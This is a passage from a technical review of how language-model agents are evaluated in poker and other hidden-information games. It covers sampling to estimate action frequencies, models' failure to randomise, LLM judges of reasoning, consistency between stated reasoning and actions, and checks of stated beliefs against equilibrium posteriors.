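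In Kuhn poker, both of player 2's mixed decisions would pass the filter, since at equilibrium player 2 folds the queen to a bet two-thirds of the time and checks the jack just as often. A player 2 who always gave the labelled answer would never bluff and never call with the queen. This player, described earlier, would score 100% despite an exploitability of 2/9.

### Finding out how often an agent takes each action

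Distance and exploitability both require the agent's probabilities, and an agent normally gives only an action. The most direct way to estimate them is to present the same decision many times, each in a fresh conversation, and count. For a true frequency *p*, the number of samples needed for a 95% margin of error *m* is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

With *p* = 1/3 and *m* = 0.1, this gives 85 samples. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number to 341. At 85 samples each, player 2's six information sets require 510 calls to the model, and a thousand poker spots require 85,000.

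Even then, a margin of 0.1 is fairly coarse. A player 2 who calls with the queen 23% of the time instead of 33% has an exploitability of 0.05 chips, nearly as large as the value of the game. Also, with 85 samples, sampling error alone would make a perfect agent's measured frequency off by about 4 percentage points on average. Foster therefore compares each model's error with the error that exact play would show at the same sample size, which is a better benchmark than zero.

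Samples from a single wording can also mislead. Foster used twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters used for the actions and the order in which the actions appeared. When the game was symmetrical, Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Pooled over the twelve versions, these replies look like an exact 50/50 mixture, although the model chose the same action every time within each version.

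An evaluator can sometimes avoid repeated sampling by reading the probabilities a model assigns to the next token (a word or part of a word) at the point where it must name an action. If the model answers immediately, one call gives the whole distribution. This works less well for a model that reasons first. Once it has written "so I should fold", the probability of folding is close to 1, so the evaluator still has to sample many separate pieces of reasoning and average over them. Some providers also don't reveal these probabilities.

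The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model for a percentage for each action. Wang and colleagues did this for poker, and Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, did it for choices among 300 airports, where they judged the other two methods infeasible. The destinations their models rated most probable stabilized within a few repeated requests. However, different models gave quite different distributions, so a stable answer is not necessarily correct. Stated percentages also don't show how the model would act.

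Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared asking a model for one answer at a time with asking it to describe the distribution. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Over five such tasks, eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time had average total variation distances of 0.43 to 0.52 from the target distribution, while two that asked for a description had 0.03.

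The description was easy in these tasks because the prompt stated the probabilities. But the gap also appeared on public opinion questions, where the model had to supply the probabilities itself. Its descriptions were on average 0.22 away from real survey results, while its pooled answers from playing one respondent at a time were 0.46 away.

The token probabilities matched the samples. On some tasks, the model's top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next. No sampling setting the provider allows can turn those odds into a 70/30 split.

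Asking an agent for percentages tests whether it can state the correct mixture of actions, but testing whether it plays that mixture requires sampling its actions. The distance of 0.211 that Wang and colleagues report for unaided models applies only to the stated mixture, and the models' play could be much further from the solver's.

### How well language models randomise

Language models are very bad at mixing without help, even though they produce text by random sampling. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time, and just above 50% they switched to "1". Requesting ten answers in one reply brought the average closer to the target, but the results were too regular. With a target of 15%, most models usually gave exactly one "1" in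 every ten answers, whereas independent draws would often give none, two or three.

The models failed in the same way when they had to find the mixture themselves. In a problem from genetics, the best policy was to assign an ambiguous piece of RNA to gene A 40% of the time. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested worked this out but then almost never chose A.

Foster's results from November 2026 show that newer models have the same problem. He tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When one action had a higher stated probability than the other, Haiku and Gemini chose it every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Showing the models their previous choices led some of them to fill quotas. With a target of one third, Gemma 4 chose the action exactly three times in 44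 of 48 ten-choice sequences, whereas independent draws would produce that count in about 12.

Training is at least part of the cause. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo-2 after each training stage and found that its distance from the requested distributions rose every time, from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 at the end. Rewarding a model for the single best answer would plausibly have this effect.

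In the game with the enlarged prize, all six of Foster's models chose Top far more often as the prize grew. At eight times the base amount, they chose it in at least 95% of replies, while equilibrium requires 50%. People do much the same, with 96% of human players choosing Top in the original experiment. In many replies, the models worked out the equilibrium mixture correctly but then chose one action anyway. Gemma 4 noted in one reply that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

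This is partly defensible, because the prompt described a single game against a stranger, and both actions are worth the same against an equilibrium opponent. The frequency mistake is in the policy rather than in any individual reply, and an opponent can exploit it when playing the same model many times or playing many copies of it.

GPT-5.3 shows a related weakness in poker. Provost and colleagues found that when it faced an opening raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the others it played. An opponent who sees it re-raise therefore knows roughly what it holds.

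A random number generator fixes most of the problem when the model knows the target probabilities. All six of Foster's models used one when it was available in nearly every task that stated those probabilities, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about the error expected from exact play. An evaluator who supplies a generator can better tell whether a model chose the wrong mixture or failed to carry out the one it chose.

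In the game itself, the models had to decide whether randomising was worthwhile. Haiku used the generator almost every time and came close to equilibrium. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical but in only 7% when Row's prize was larger, and its play got no closer to equilibrium. Even with the generator available, an opponent who had studied a model's earlier choices could earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no statistically clear gain against Haiku and Luna.

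## Checking written reasoning against the action and the solver

Action frequencies and value losses measure how well an agent plays, but not whether its written reasoning makes sense, because an agent can fold a queen for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason. An evaluator can check the reasoning by splitting it into steps, from the numbers the agent starts with to the action it takes, and testing each step separately. Two studies from 2026 applied parts of this method to poker agents and reached apparently opposite conclusions about where the reasoning fails.

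### The steps from hand strength to action

Written poker reasoning usually starts from equity and pot odds. Equity is a hand's chance of winning if the players show their cards, with a tie counting as half a win. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that a player must pay to call. If the pot holds *P* chips, including the opponent's bet, and a call costs *c*, a player with equity *e* gains

*e* × (*P* + *c*) − *c*

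on average by calling instead of folding, provided nobody bets again. This is positive when *e* is greater than *c*/(*P* + *c*), so the player should call when equity exceeds the pot odds. In Kuhn poker, a player facing a bet sees three chips in the pot and must pay one, so the pot odds are 1/4. A queen wins only against the jack, so this is the familiar rule of calling when the jack is more than 25% likely.

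| Step | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "My equity is 40% and the pot odds are 25%" | Compare with the computed equity and pot odds |
| Rule | "Call when equity exceeds the pot odds" | Compare the actions it recommends with the solver's action values |
| Conclusion | "So I should call" | Apply the stated rule to the stated inputs |
| Action | The agent calls | Compare with the stated conclusion |

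Only the checks on the inputs and the rule need outside numbers, and these are easy to get wrong. For example, equity depends on which hands the opponent might hold. In Kuhn poker, a queen beats a random other card half the time, but it beats only a quarter of the hands that an equilibrium player 2 bets after a check. An agent that writes "50%" when facing that bet has correctly calculated the queen's equity against a random card, but it needed the equity against the hands player 2 bets.

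The evaluator should also compute equity from the information available to the player, not from the opponent's actual card. If player 2 holds the king, the queen has no chance of winning, but 25% is still the right estimate for a player who can't see the king. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, applies this principle to whole policies. Its reference policy has no access to information hidden from the agent, because comparing the agent with a better-informed policy would not separate losses due to missing information from losses due to failing to act on known information.

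### Asking another model to judge

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to grade the reasoning of five models, including GPT-4.1-mini itself, in Leduc poker and limit hold'em. They sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per model, and the judge scored each from 0 to 2 on three scales. The heuristic reasoning scale gives 0 for pure rules of thumb and 2 for reasoning from game theory or probability. For the factual scale, the judge also received equities and likely hands from other programs. The consistency scale measures whether the reasoning implies the action taken.

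| Model | Leduc: principled | Leduc: factual | Leduc: consistent | Limit: principled | Limit: factual | Limit: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

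Every model scored highest on consistency, and scores for factual accuracy varied the most. Still, no model reached 2 for consistency, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the models have a "knowing-doing gap", in which they reason soundly and then act differently.

These averages don't show how often an action contradicted the reasoning. The judge gives 0 if the reasoning clearly points to a different action, and 1 if it is ambiguous or "suggests multiple options". In Leduc poker, o4-mini lost 0.15 points on average, so the share of its actions that contradicted its reasoning could be anywhere from 0%, if all the lost points came from ones, to 7.5%, if they all came from zeros. For Qwen2.5-3B, the range is 0% to about 24%. The paper cites an appendix for the proportion of mismatches, but the appendix doesn't contain it.

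The rubric also handles mixed strategies poorly. If an agent holding the queen faces a bet, it might write, "I should call a third of the time, and my random number falls in the fold range", and then fold. This reasoning follows the equilibrium exactly, but a judge who applies the rubric literally would give it a 1 because it suggests more than one option.

The paper's main example of a gap between reasoning and action doesn't contain one. Lin and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-3B as correctly deciding that a ten and a three should fold, and then raising. In the transcript they print, the model holds a ten and a two of different suits, calls this a "suited connector", concludes that raising is optimal, and raises. The model misdescribes its hand, but its action follows from its conclusion. Their GPT-4o example does contain a mismatch. The model holds a king and a ten, argues that the hand is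 too weak to continue, writes that the optimal decision is to call, and then folds. The fold contradicts the conclusion but fits the argument before it, so even a careful human judge might be unsure how to score it.

The evidence that the judge works is weak. Lin and colleagues tested it on 20 pieces of professional-style reasoning that they had prepared with GPT-5. It gave all 20 full marks, which they describe as high agreement with human judgement, but a judge that gave full marks to everything would have produced the same result. They had also used good, medium and poor examples to refine the judge's instructions until its scores matched their own, so those examples can't serve as an independent test.

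They also had GPT-5 regrade the reasoning of a model they had trained. GPT-5's average scores were within 0.04 of GPT-4.1-mini's on every scale. But nearly all these scores were close to 2, so the averages would have been similar even if the two judges had given lower scores to different texts. In the main comparison, GPT-4.1-mini gave itself the highest factual score in Leduc poker.

In *TriEx* (Ziyi Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six model judges rated how faithful hold'em agents' explanations were. Their ratings had rank correlations of only 0.29 to 0.39 with a rule-based checker's scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The checker scored only the action, using criteria such as pot odds, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the judges were wrong.

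A second test used opponents with fixed, known strategies. The judges were right 95% to almost 100% of the time about whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated a trait such as aggressiveness. Their numerical scores for how well the agent's descriptions fitted the opponents' behaviour were far less reliable, with rank correlations from 0.12 to 0.72 depending on the judge. Model judges therefore seem better suited to answering questions like "does this reasoning support a fold?" than to giving numerical scores.

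### Asking the agent for an explicit decision

Yufeng Wang made agents state their conclusions in a fixed format, so that a program, rather than a judge, can compare them with the agents' actions. Four copies of the same model played hold'em at one table, each with different instructions. One copy had to reason step by step, write a line such as "DECISION: fold", and then submit its action on a separate line.

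Another program inferred the conclusion by searching the free text for phrases such as "should raise". By this method, 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's actions contradicted its conclusions, as did 22% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and 33% of DeepSeek-v4-pro's. With the decision line, the rates were 0.3%, 1.8% and 0%. Yufeng Wang attributes the phrase search's high contradiction rates mostly to texts that mention several actions in passing, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". The phrase search also found no conclusion in 24% to 56% of the texts.

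The near-zero rates show that the agents carry out the decisions they announce, but not that those decisions follow from the preceding argument. The decision line comes immediately before the action, so the agent only has to repeat a word. If its prose argues for a fold but the decision line and the action are both "raise", the comparison finds no inconsistency. The phrase search could in principle detect such a case, but the paper gives no hand count of how many hits were real contradictions.

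A separate run of 50 hands with Claude Haiku 4.5 tested that step. The model had to write its equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision on four labelled lines. The rule, given in the prompt, was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise call. The stated numbers and the rule imply one decision, so a program can check whether the model's decision matches it.

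The model chose the reference action in 60.6% of 791 decisions. Among the errors that Yufeng Wang could interpret, 65% contradicted the model's own numbers and rule, 19% came from a badly wrong equity estimate, and 16% were close to a threshold. In one case, the model estimated its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 25%, and correctly worked out that it should raise with equity above 30%. It then wrote that 42% was "not significantly above" 30%, and called. In 97% of these contradictions, the model should have raised under its own rule but did something more passive, whereas simple arithmetic mistakes would go in both directions.

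### An equity threshold is not an equilibrium

The reference in this study is nearly the same threshold rule, applied to an equity estimate from 500 simulated deals. It isn't an equilibrium, and Yufeng Wang doesn't present it as one. The rule doesn't account for bluffing or for the tendency of weaker hands to fold to a raise while stronger ones stay in.

In Kuhn poker, a player who follows such a rule can play very badly. Suppose player 2 computes equity against a random card. After a check, the queen has an equity of 50% and there is nothing to call, so player 2 bets. The jack has no equity, so player 2 never bluffs. Facing a bet, player 2 calls with every queen. Player 1 can respond by checking every queen and jack and folding them to a bet, which earns an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. Although player 2 follows the rule 100% of the time, the policy therefore has an exploitability of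 2/9, as high as that of the player 2 who never bluffs and always folds the queen.

The 60.6% figure therefore does not measure how well the model plays. It is also somewhat noisy because an equity estimate from 500 deals has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points near 50%, almost as wide as the 5-point band in the rule.

The finding that the model contradicted its own premises still holds, because it doesn't depend on whether the rule is good poker. But the contradictions behind the "65% of errors" figure make up at most about a quarter of all decisions, since the model disagreed with the reference in 39.4% of decisions. The count also leaves out decisions that contradicted the stated premises but matched the reference. Applying the stated rule to the stated numbers at all 791 decisions would give a more direct measure of consistency.

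The model also did not choose the rule. Raising with 42% equity is often a poor play, so the model may have called because of something it had learned about poker and then fitted that decision to the required format. Its text would still be a bad account of why it called, but the call might be better than the raise. An evaluator with a solver could check this by comparing the action values of calling and raising.

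Yufeng Wang also reports that putting a decision rule in the prompt doesn't help. Agents given one matched the reference 49% to 55% of the time, at or near the lowest rate for each of the three models. But the prompt allowed them to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference required a raise once the gap reached 5 points, so an agent could follow its instructions and still be marked wrong for calling. These agents also had to answer without written reasoning. *PokerSkill* (2026), by contrast, reports that detailed written poker rules let language models play two-player no-limit hold'em competitively without training or a solver, so Wang's result may reflect this particular prompt more than rules in general.

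### How far the two studies conflict

Lin and colleagues find a gap between reasoning and action, while Yufeng Wang finds almost none between conclusion and action. These findings can both be right because the judge in the first study compares the action with the whole text, not just the conclusion. It can therefore deduct points when an agent misapplies its own rule and then acts on the bad conclusion. Yufeng Wang counts the same behaviour as a reasoning failure followed by a consistent action.

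An earlier paper, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily the term "knowing-doing gap" can cover both. It tested Gemma2 27B on a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The model had to calculate a score for each option, combining its past payoff with a bonus for uncertainty, and then choose the highest-scoring one. It identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it still chose the best-scoring option among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and the best option overall only 21% of the time. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* describes this as knowing without doing, but in Yufeng Wang's terms the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its own numbers.

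The studies do conflict if the low consistency scores come from agents that clearly announce one action and take another. GPT-4o did this once in the printed examples, but nobody has counted how often the graded models did. The models also differ: Qwen2.5-3B is tiny and old by 2026 standards, and it might well fail a test that Claude Haiku 4.5 passes. Training a model to reason may also matter. On non-game tasks that require an external tool, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the share of cases where a model judges rightly but acts wrongly and subtracts the share where it judges wrongly but acts rightly. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the version trained to reason.

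A better test would remove the conclusion from each text and ask several judges which action the remaining reasoning supports. Model judges are comparatively good at choosing between categories, and the test would catch reasoning that argues for a fold but concludes with a raise. When the solver's strategy mixes actions, the agent should state a percentage for each action instead of a single decision. The evaluator can then check whether the reasoning supports those percentages and, over repeated samples, whether the agent plays each action that often.

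An agent's text can match its action perfectly without having influenced it. *TriEx* tested for influence by having agents keep numerical profiles of their opponents, then changing one number, such as an opponent's aggressiveness, while leaving the rest of the prompt the same. The agents' actions changed about a quarter of the time, and 88% to 89% of those changes went in the expected direction. The profiles therefore had some effect on play, though the agents' explanations might have had none.

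### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

A solver's output contains no reasons, so an evaluator has nothing to compare with an agent's explanation of why to bet one hand and check a similar one. Han Wang and colleagues instead judged the verbal rules they drew from solver data by how useful they were to a reader. A good explanation should help someone predict the solver's frequencies for a hand they haven't seen.

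The researchers gave eight configurations of language models a hold'em situation and a hand, and asked for a percentage for each action without showing them the solver's answer. Some prompts added numerical summaries, such as the hand's equity and expected value. Others added the hand's path through the researchers' decision tree, which is the series of tests that led to the tree's answer. The full rule also included a comparison with other hands that the solver plays differently in the same situation. The researchers repeated the experiment with a small version of Liar's Dice.

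| Added to the prompt | Distance from solver, hold'em | Distance from solver, Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Numerical summaries | 0.256 | 0.171 |
| Path through the tree | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| Full rule with comparisons | 0.100 | 0.105 |

In hold'em, the full rule also raised agreement with the solver's most frequent action from 57.2% to 76.1%. More information alone doesn't explain the gain, since the numerical summaries made the predictions worse. The comparisons with other hands helped much more in hold'em than in Liar's Dice. Han Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a player in their version of Liar's Dice can have only six different rolls, which leaves few useful comparisons.

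One of their examples is a ten and a nine facing a raise when the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five. GPT-5.5 answered 88% fold, although the solver never folds this hand. The rule contrasted this hand with a jack and a four, which the solver always folds. Both hands need a seven to make a straight, but the ten and nine would then make the best possible one, and their overall prospects are better. With the rule, GPT-5.5 answered 59% call and 41% raise, close to the solver's 63% and 37%.

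The benefit was much smaller when the models didn't need correcting. In 342 cases where an unaided model had already picked the solver's most frequent action, the full rule reduced the distance only from 0.119 to 0.101. It also led the models to switch away from that action in about a fifth of these cases. Most of the overall gain over the unaided models therefore seems to come from fixing large errors.

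The choice of comparison hands is a more serious concern. To stop models from copying an answer, the researchers used a filter that allowed only hands whose solver frequencies differed from the hidden answer by at least 0.20 on their measure. But a sample prompt in the paper can't have passed this filter. It asks about the king and nine of diamonds while showing the solver's frequencies for the king and nine of hearts. The two hands have identical frequencies, and the model's answer was almost exactly right.

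But the filter uses the hidden answer, so the displayed hands reveal some information about it. With three actions, a difference of 0.20 on this measure means at least 30% of the probability lies on different actions. If a displayed hand always folds, the hidden hand can fold at most 70% of the time. The prompt didn't mention this, but a rule built on contrasts would naturally push a model's answer away from the displayed hands and towards the right one. A useful control would show the same hands without the rule, or choose the hands without using the hidden answer.

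Missing answers matter less. With the full rule, the researchers could read only 15, 29 and 68 of the 100 answers from three of the configurations, and the configurations with 15 and 29 had the two lowest distances. Leaving out all three changes the averages only slightly, to 0.209 without help and 0.106 with the full rule. On the same hands, the distance was still lower with the full rule (0.100) than with the tree path (0.170).

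The rules also describe the tree, which only approximates the solver. To keep the tree readable, Han Wang and colleagues limited it to five numbers at each branching point, which left it at a distance of 0.087 from the solver. In two hold'em endgames where they could compute exploitability exactly, trees with this limit were exploitable for about 0.35% of the pot, compared with 0.14% for trees that could use every number. An explanation that people can read may therefore be less accurate, but in these endgames the loss was small.

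The same test could grade an agent's own explanations. An evaluator would give the agent's explanation to a second model and measure whether it helps that model predict the solver's play with similar hands. If the second model instead tries to predict the agent's play, the test measures whether the explanation describes the agent's behaviour, even where that behaviour is wrong.

An explanation can predict an agent's actions correctly and still give a bad reason for them. For example, "Bluff with the jack a third of the time, because jacks are lucky" lets a reader predict exactly how often player 2 bluffs in Kuhn poker. The evaluator can expose the bad reason by changing the game. If the bet is reduced to half a chip, the correct bluffing rate falls to one in five. A reader can work out the new rate from the fact that the bluffs must make player 1 indifferent between calling and folding a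 queen, but not from the claim that jacks are lucky.

### When the agent can call the solver

Lin and colleagues also built ToolPoker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can query a solver while reasoning. A single query returns the solver's recommended action, equities, and the hands each player might hold. The model then finishes its explanation and acts.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 5,000 written examples. GPT-5-mini wrote the reasoning in these examples after receiving the solver's action and the relevant numbers. It followed an eight-step template that covered topics such as likely hands and pot size. The researchers filtered out weak examples using the same three scales they later used to grade the trained model. They then rewarded the model for choosing the solver's action, following the required format and making successful queries, but not for giving a sound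 explanation.

The table compares ToolPoker with other versions of the same model in Leduc poker. The last column gives the result of 100 games against a CFR+ policy. That is too few games to separate close results, but some of the differences are large.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Principled | Factual | Consistent | Chips won against CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
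| Imitation, then self-play | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then rewards based on solver regrets | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 |
| ToolPoker without the reward for the solver's action | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.45 | −54.5 |
| ToolPoker | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | −3.0 |

ToolPoker's scores are close to perfect, but a model could get them mostly by repeating the solver's numbers, endorsing its recommended action and taking that action. The factual scale compares the text with computed equities and likely hands, which is the kind of information the solver has just given the model. The consistency scale compares the action with reasoning that already includes the solver's recommendation.

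The score for principled reasoning appears to measure mainly style. After imitation and self-play, the model's score rose from 0.95 to 1.89, although its factual accuracy barely improved and it lost more chips than before. ToolPoker without the reward for the solver's action also scored 1.89 but played far worse than the full version. The examples had taught these models to write in a style that the judge scored highly.

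This style can hide errors, as in one transcript from the version with rewards based on solver regrets. The model had no access to a solver, but it wrote that the equilibrium "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0" and cited regret tables in support. Calling wasn't a legal action, since the opponent hadn't bet. A sample of ToolPoker's training data also ends with a call when the only legal actions are to raise, fold or check. In its text, each player has contributed 10 chips to the pot, but the query to the solver gives 6.

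Using a solver is a sensible way to play poker, but the resulting scores measure the model and solver together. Lin and colleagues report that when the solver was only sometimes available, factual accuracy fell first while the other two scores stayed fairly high. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the structure of strategic reasoning. But the score for principled reasoning fell little in the versions that played badly, so the model may equally have learned only the vocabulary.

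An evaluator could separate these possibilities by removing the solver and checking the model's equities, conclusions and actions against the solver's hidden output. The evaluator could also give the model a corrupted result. Suppose the tool reports that a jack in Kuhn poker has 80% equity against a bet. A model reasoning from the rules should reject this figure, because the jack is the lowest card and can't win a showdown. If it instead writes a fluent justification for calling, it is only paraphrasing the tool.

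## Checking stated beliefs against computed ones

An agent's written reasoning often suggests what the agent thinks the opponent holds, but a phrase like "probably bluffing" is hard to score. It is simpler to ask the agent for the probabilities of the opponent's possible hands and apply the tests of correctness and consistency described earlier.

### Two checks at one decision

The belief error is the total variation distance between the agent's stated belief and the equilibrium posterior. The consistency check tests whether the agent's action is a best response to its stated belief, even if that belief is inaccurate.

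Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces an opening bet. The equilibrium posterior is again 25% for the jack and 75% for the king, and calling and folding are both worth −1.

An agent says that the jack and the king are equally likely, and folds. Its belief error is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. Its value loss is zero, because folding is as good as calling against an equilibrium opponent. But the fold contradicts the agent's stated belief, because if the jack were 50% likely, calling would break even on average and folding would lose one chip.

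The consistency check treats small and large contradictions alike. An agent that says the jack is 26% likely and folds also fails, though by its own estimate calling is only slightly better. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) instead measures the size of the contradiction, as the expected value of the best action minus that of the action taken, both calculated under the agent's stated belief. This gap is 0.04 chips for the agent that said 26% and one chip for the agent that said 50%.

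An agent whose belief is exactly right can't fail either version at this decision. At 25%, both actions are best responses, so the agent passes even if it makes the frequency mistake of always folding the queen.

Kingston and colleagues chose total variation distance over KL divergence, a common alternative, because KL divergence can be infinite. An agent that is certain the opponent has the king gives zero probability to another card the opponent may well hold. The agent's stated belief is then at a total variation distance of 0.25 from the posterior, but the KL divergence is infinite, and one such answer would make an average over thousands of decisions infinite too.

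### Three small models in five games

Kingston and colleagues ran both checks at every decision of three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, one-die Liar's Dice, four-card Goofspiel and 2×2 Dark Hex. Each model faced four opponents: a program that always bets, a program trained by self-play, the CFR+ reference policy, and a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. In Goofspiel and Dark Hex, the last program used a fixed policy instead.

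Each model played 10,000 hands against each opponent in each game, for about 1.2 million decisions in total. In the main runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands and always gave their most likely answer (temperature 0).

At each decision, the model chose an action in one call. In a second call, which described the same situation but didn't reveal the action, it gave probabilities for the opponent's hidden state. The model therefore couldn't tailor its stated belief to justify the action.

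| Model | Belief error | Error of a uniform belief | Error of a belief that never updates | Agreement with stated belief | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 43.1% | 37.5% |

The models' belief errors are too similar to rank the models, since the errors vary far more between games, from about 0.2 in Kuhn poker to about 0.65 in Goofspiel for Qwen and Mistral. All three models did better than a uniform belief over all the values the prompt asked about.

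Some stated beliefs are wrong regardless of how the opponent plays. Leduc poker has two cards of each rank, so a player whose card matches the shared card knows that the opponent can't hold that rank. The prompt included this rule and an instruction to answer zero for that rank, but the models still gave it some probability. This mistake accounts for nearly all of the 5–10% of Leduc beliefs that put probability on the wrong set of cards.

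### The agent that never updates

Kingston and colleagues compare the three models with a belief that never updates. This baseline takes the equilibrium posterior at a player's first decision of the hand and repeats it from then on, so it is exactly right at every first decision. They conclude from the comparison that an agent could beat all three models by stating the odds of the deal and never changing them, but the baseline they computed is stronger than that agent.

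In Kuhn poker, player 2 acts only once, after seeing what player 1 did, so the baseline makes no errors as player 2. An agent that actually repeated the odds of the deal would be much less accurate. Facing an opening bet, it would be off by 0.25 when holding the queen. It would be off by 0.5 when holding the jack or the king, because an equilibrium player 1 never opens by betting with the queen. The average error over the three cards is 0.42.

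A fairer comparison covers only a player's later decisions in a hand, where the baseline has no such advantage. On those decisions, the models' average errors ranged from 0.420 to 0.428 and the baseline's from 0.417 to 0.491. So the models were about as inaccurate as an agent that ignored everything the opponent had done since its first decision. The lower errors in the table come largely from first decisions, where repeating the odds of the deal is often correct.

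Qwen's beliefs in Kuhn poker show the clearest mismatch between stated and computed beliefs. A player 1 who checks the jack and then faces a bet should conclude that player 2 has the king, because in equilibrium player 2 never bets the queen there. Qwen's average error at these later decisions was 0.50, the same as if it had kept its estimate at even odds.

### Agreement by chance

A random action is a best response to the stated belief about half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. The evaluator computes this chance level by averaging the share of legal actions that are best responses at each decision.

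OLMo's 52% agreement in Kuhn poker is barely above chance, while Qwen's 44% in Liar's Dice is about three times the chance level. The raw percentages alone would make OLMo's result look better. The next table gives agreement minus chance, in percentage points, for the three games in which Kingston and colleagues could score every opponent.

| Game | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | +13 | +2 | +17 |
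| Leduc poker | +15 | +12 | +6 |
| Liar's Dice | +30 | −4 | +7 |

Near-ties don't explain the low agreement. When the researchers counted actions within 0.01 of the best value as ties, both the agreement and the level expected by chance rose, and the differences between them changed little.

The actions usually lose less value than the contradictions suggest. In Leduc poker, 88% of Qwen's actions were within 0.01 of the best value under the reference policy, but only 62% were best responses to its stated belief. Similarly, the agent that says 50% and folds the queen contradicts its stated belief but loses no value against an equilibrium opponent.

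A model might also act on a better belief than it states, in which case its actions should fit the equilibrium posterior more closely than they fit its stated beliefs. Over all games, the models' actions fitted both about equally well. Qwen's agreement was 18 points above chance with its stated beliefs and 19 with the posterior. In Kuhn poker, at least, Qwen's and Mistral's actions fitted their stated beliefs better, with agreement 13 and 17 points above chance, compared with within 2 points of chance for the posterior.

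### Actions that ignore the cards

An agent's action can also match its stated belief by accident. In Kuhn poker at temperature 0, OLMo's actions did not depend on its card, and they matched its stated belief whenever that belief happened to favour its usual action.

Kingston and colleagues call a decision state-blind if the agent took the same action on every different prompt it saw in the same seat with the same legal actions. They calculated the share of state-blind decisions for each combination of model, game and opponent. The reference policy's preferred action varied in 38 of these combinations. In 10 of those 38, all of the model's decisions were state-blind, and in another 20, some were. The 10 include all of OLMo's Kuhn games and all of Mistral's Leduc games.

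The researchers then recalculated agreement for combinations where fewer than half of the decisions were state-blind. Qwen was 19 points above chance, Mistral 17 points above and OLMo 4 points below. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the remaining combinations come from different games. Mistral's four are all in Kuhn poker, and OLMo's four are all in Liar's Dice. Only Qwen's results cover several games, so they are the best evidence that a model's actions match its stated beliefs.

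State-blindness also depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the model. When the researchers repeated the experiment at temperature 0.2, which allows some randomness, the number of fully state-blind combinations fell from 16 to 5. These counts include games where the reference's preferred action doesn't vary either. OLMo's state-blind share in Kuhn poker fell from 100% to zero. Some of this drop may be noise, since an occasional random action also stops an agent's play from being constant.

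Whether a model responded to its card also depended on the prompt's wording. With an earlier version, it was Mistral that ignored its card in Kuhn poker, while OLMo mostly responded to its own, so neither model should be described as ignoring its cards in general. The belief results varied less. At temperature 0.2, belief errors ranged from 0.252 to 0.298 and agreement from 40% to 54%, close to the original figures.

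Memory made actions more varied but didn't clearly improve beliefs. The models received a running summary of earlier hands in one set of runs, and also a transcript of recent hands in another. Repetitive play fell in 9 of the 13 pairings of model and game where it could have fallen, but in only 4 pairings at temperature 0.2. Any longer prompt might have had this effect, and the researchers didn't test a prompt of equal length without the history.

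With the fullest memory, average belief errors rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for Qwen, from 0.28 to 0.34 for OLMo and from 0.29 to 0.36 for Mistral. Memory may not have made the beliefs worse, because the averages with memory include more results from Goofspiel, where the errors are largest. More of those results passed the researchers' rule for which scores to keep.

### When to withhold a score

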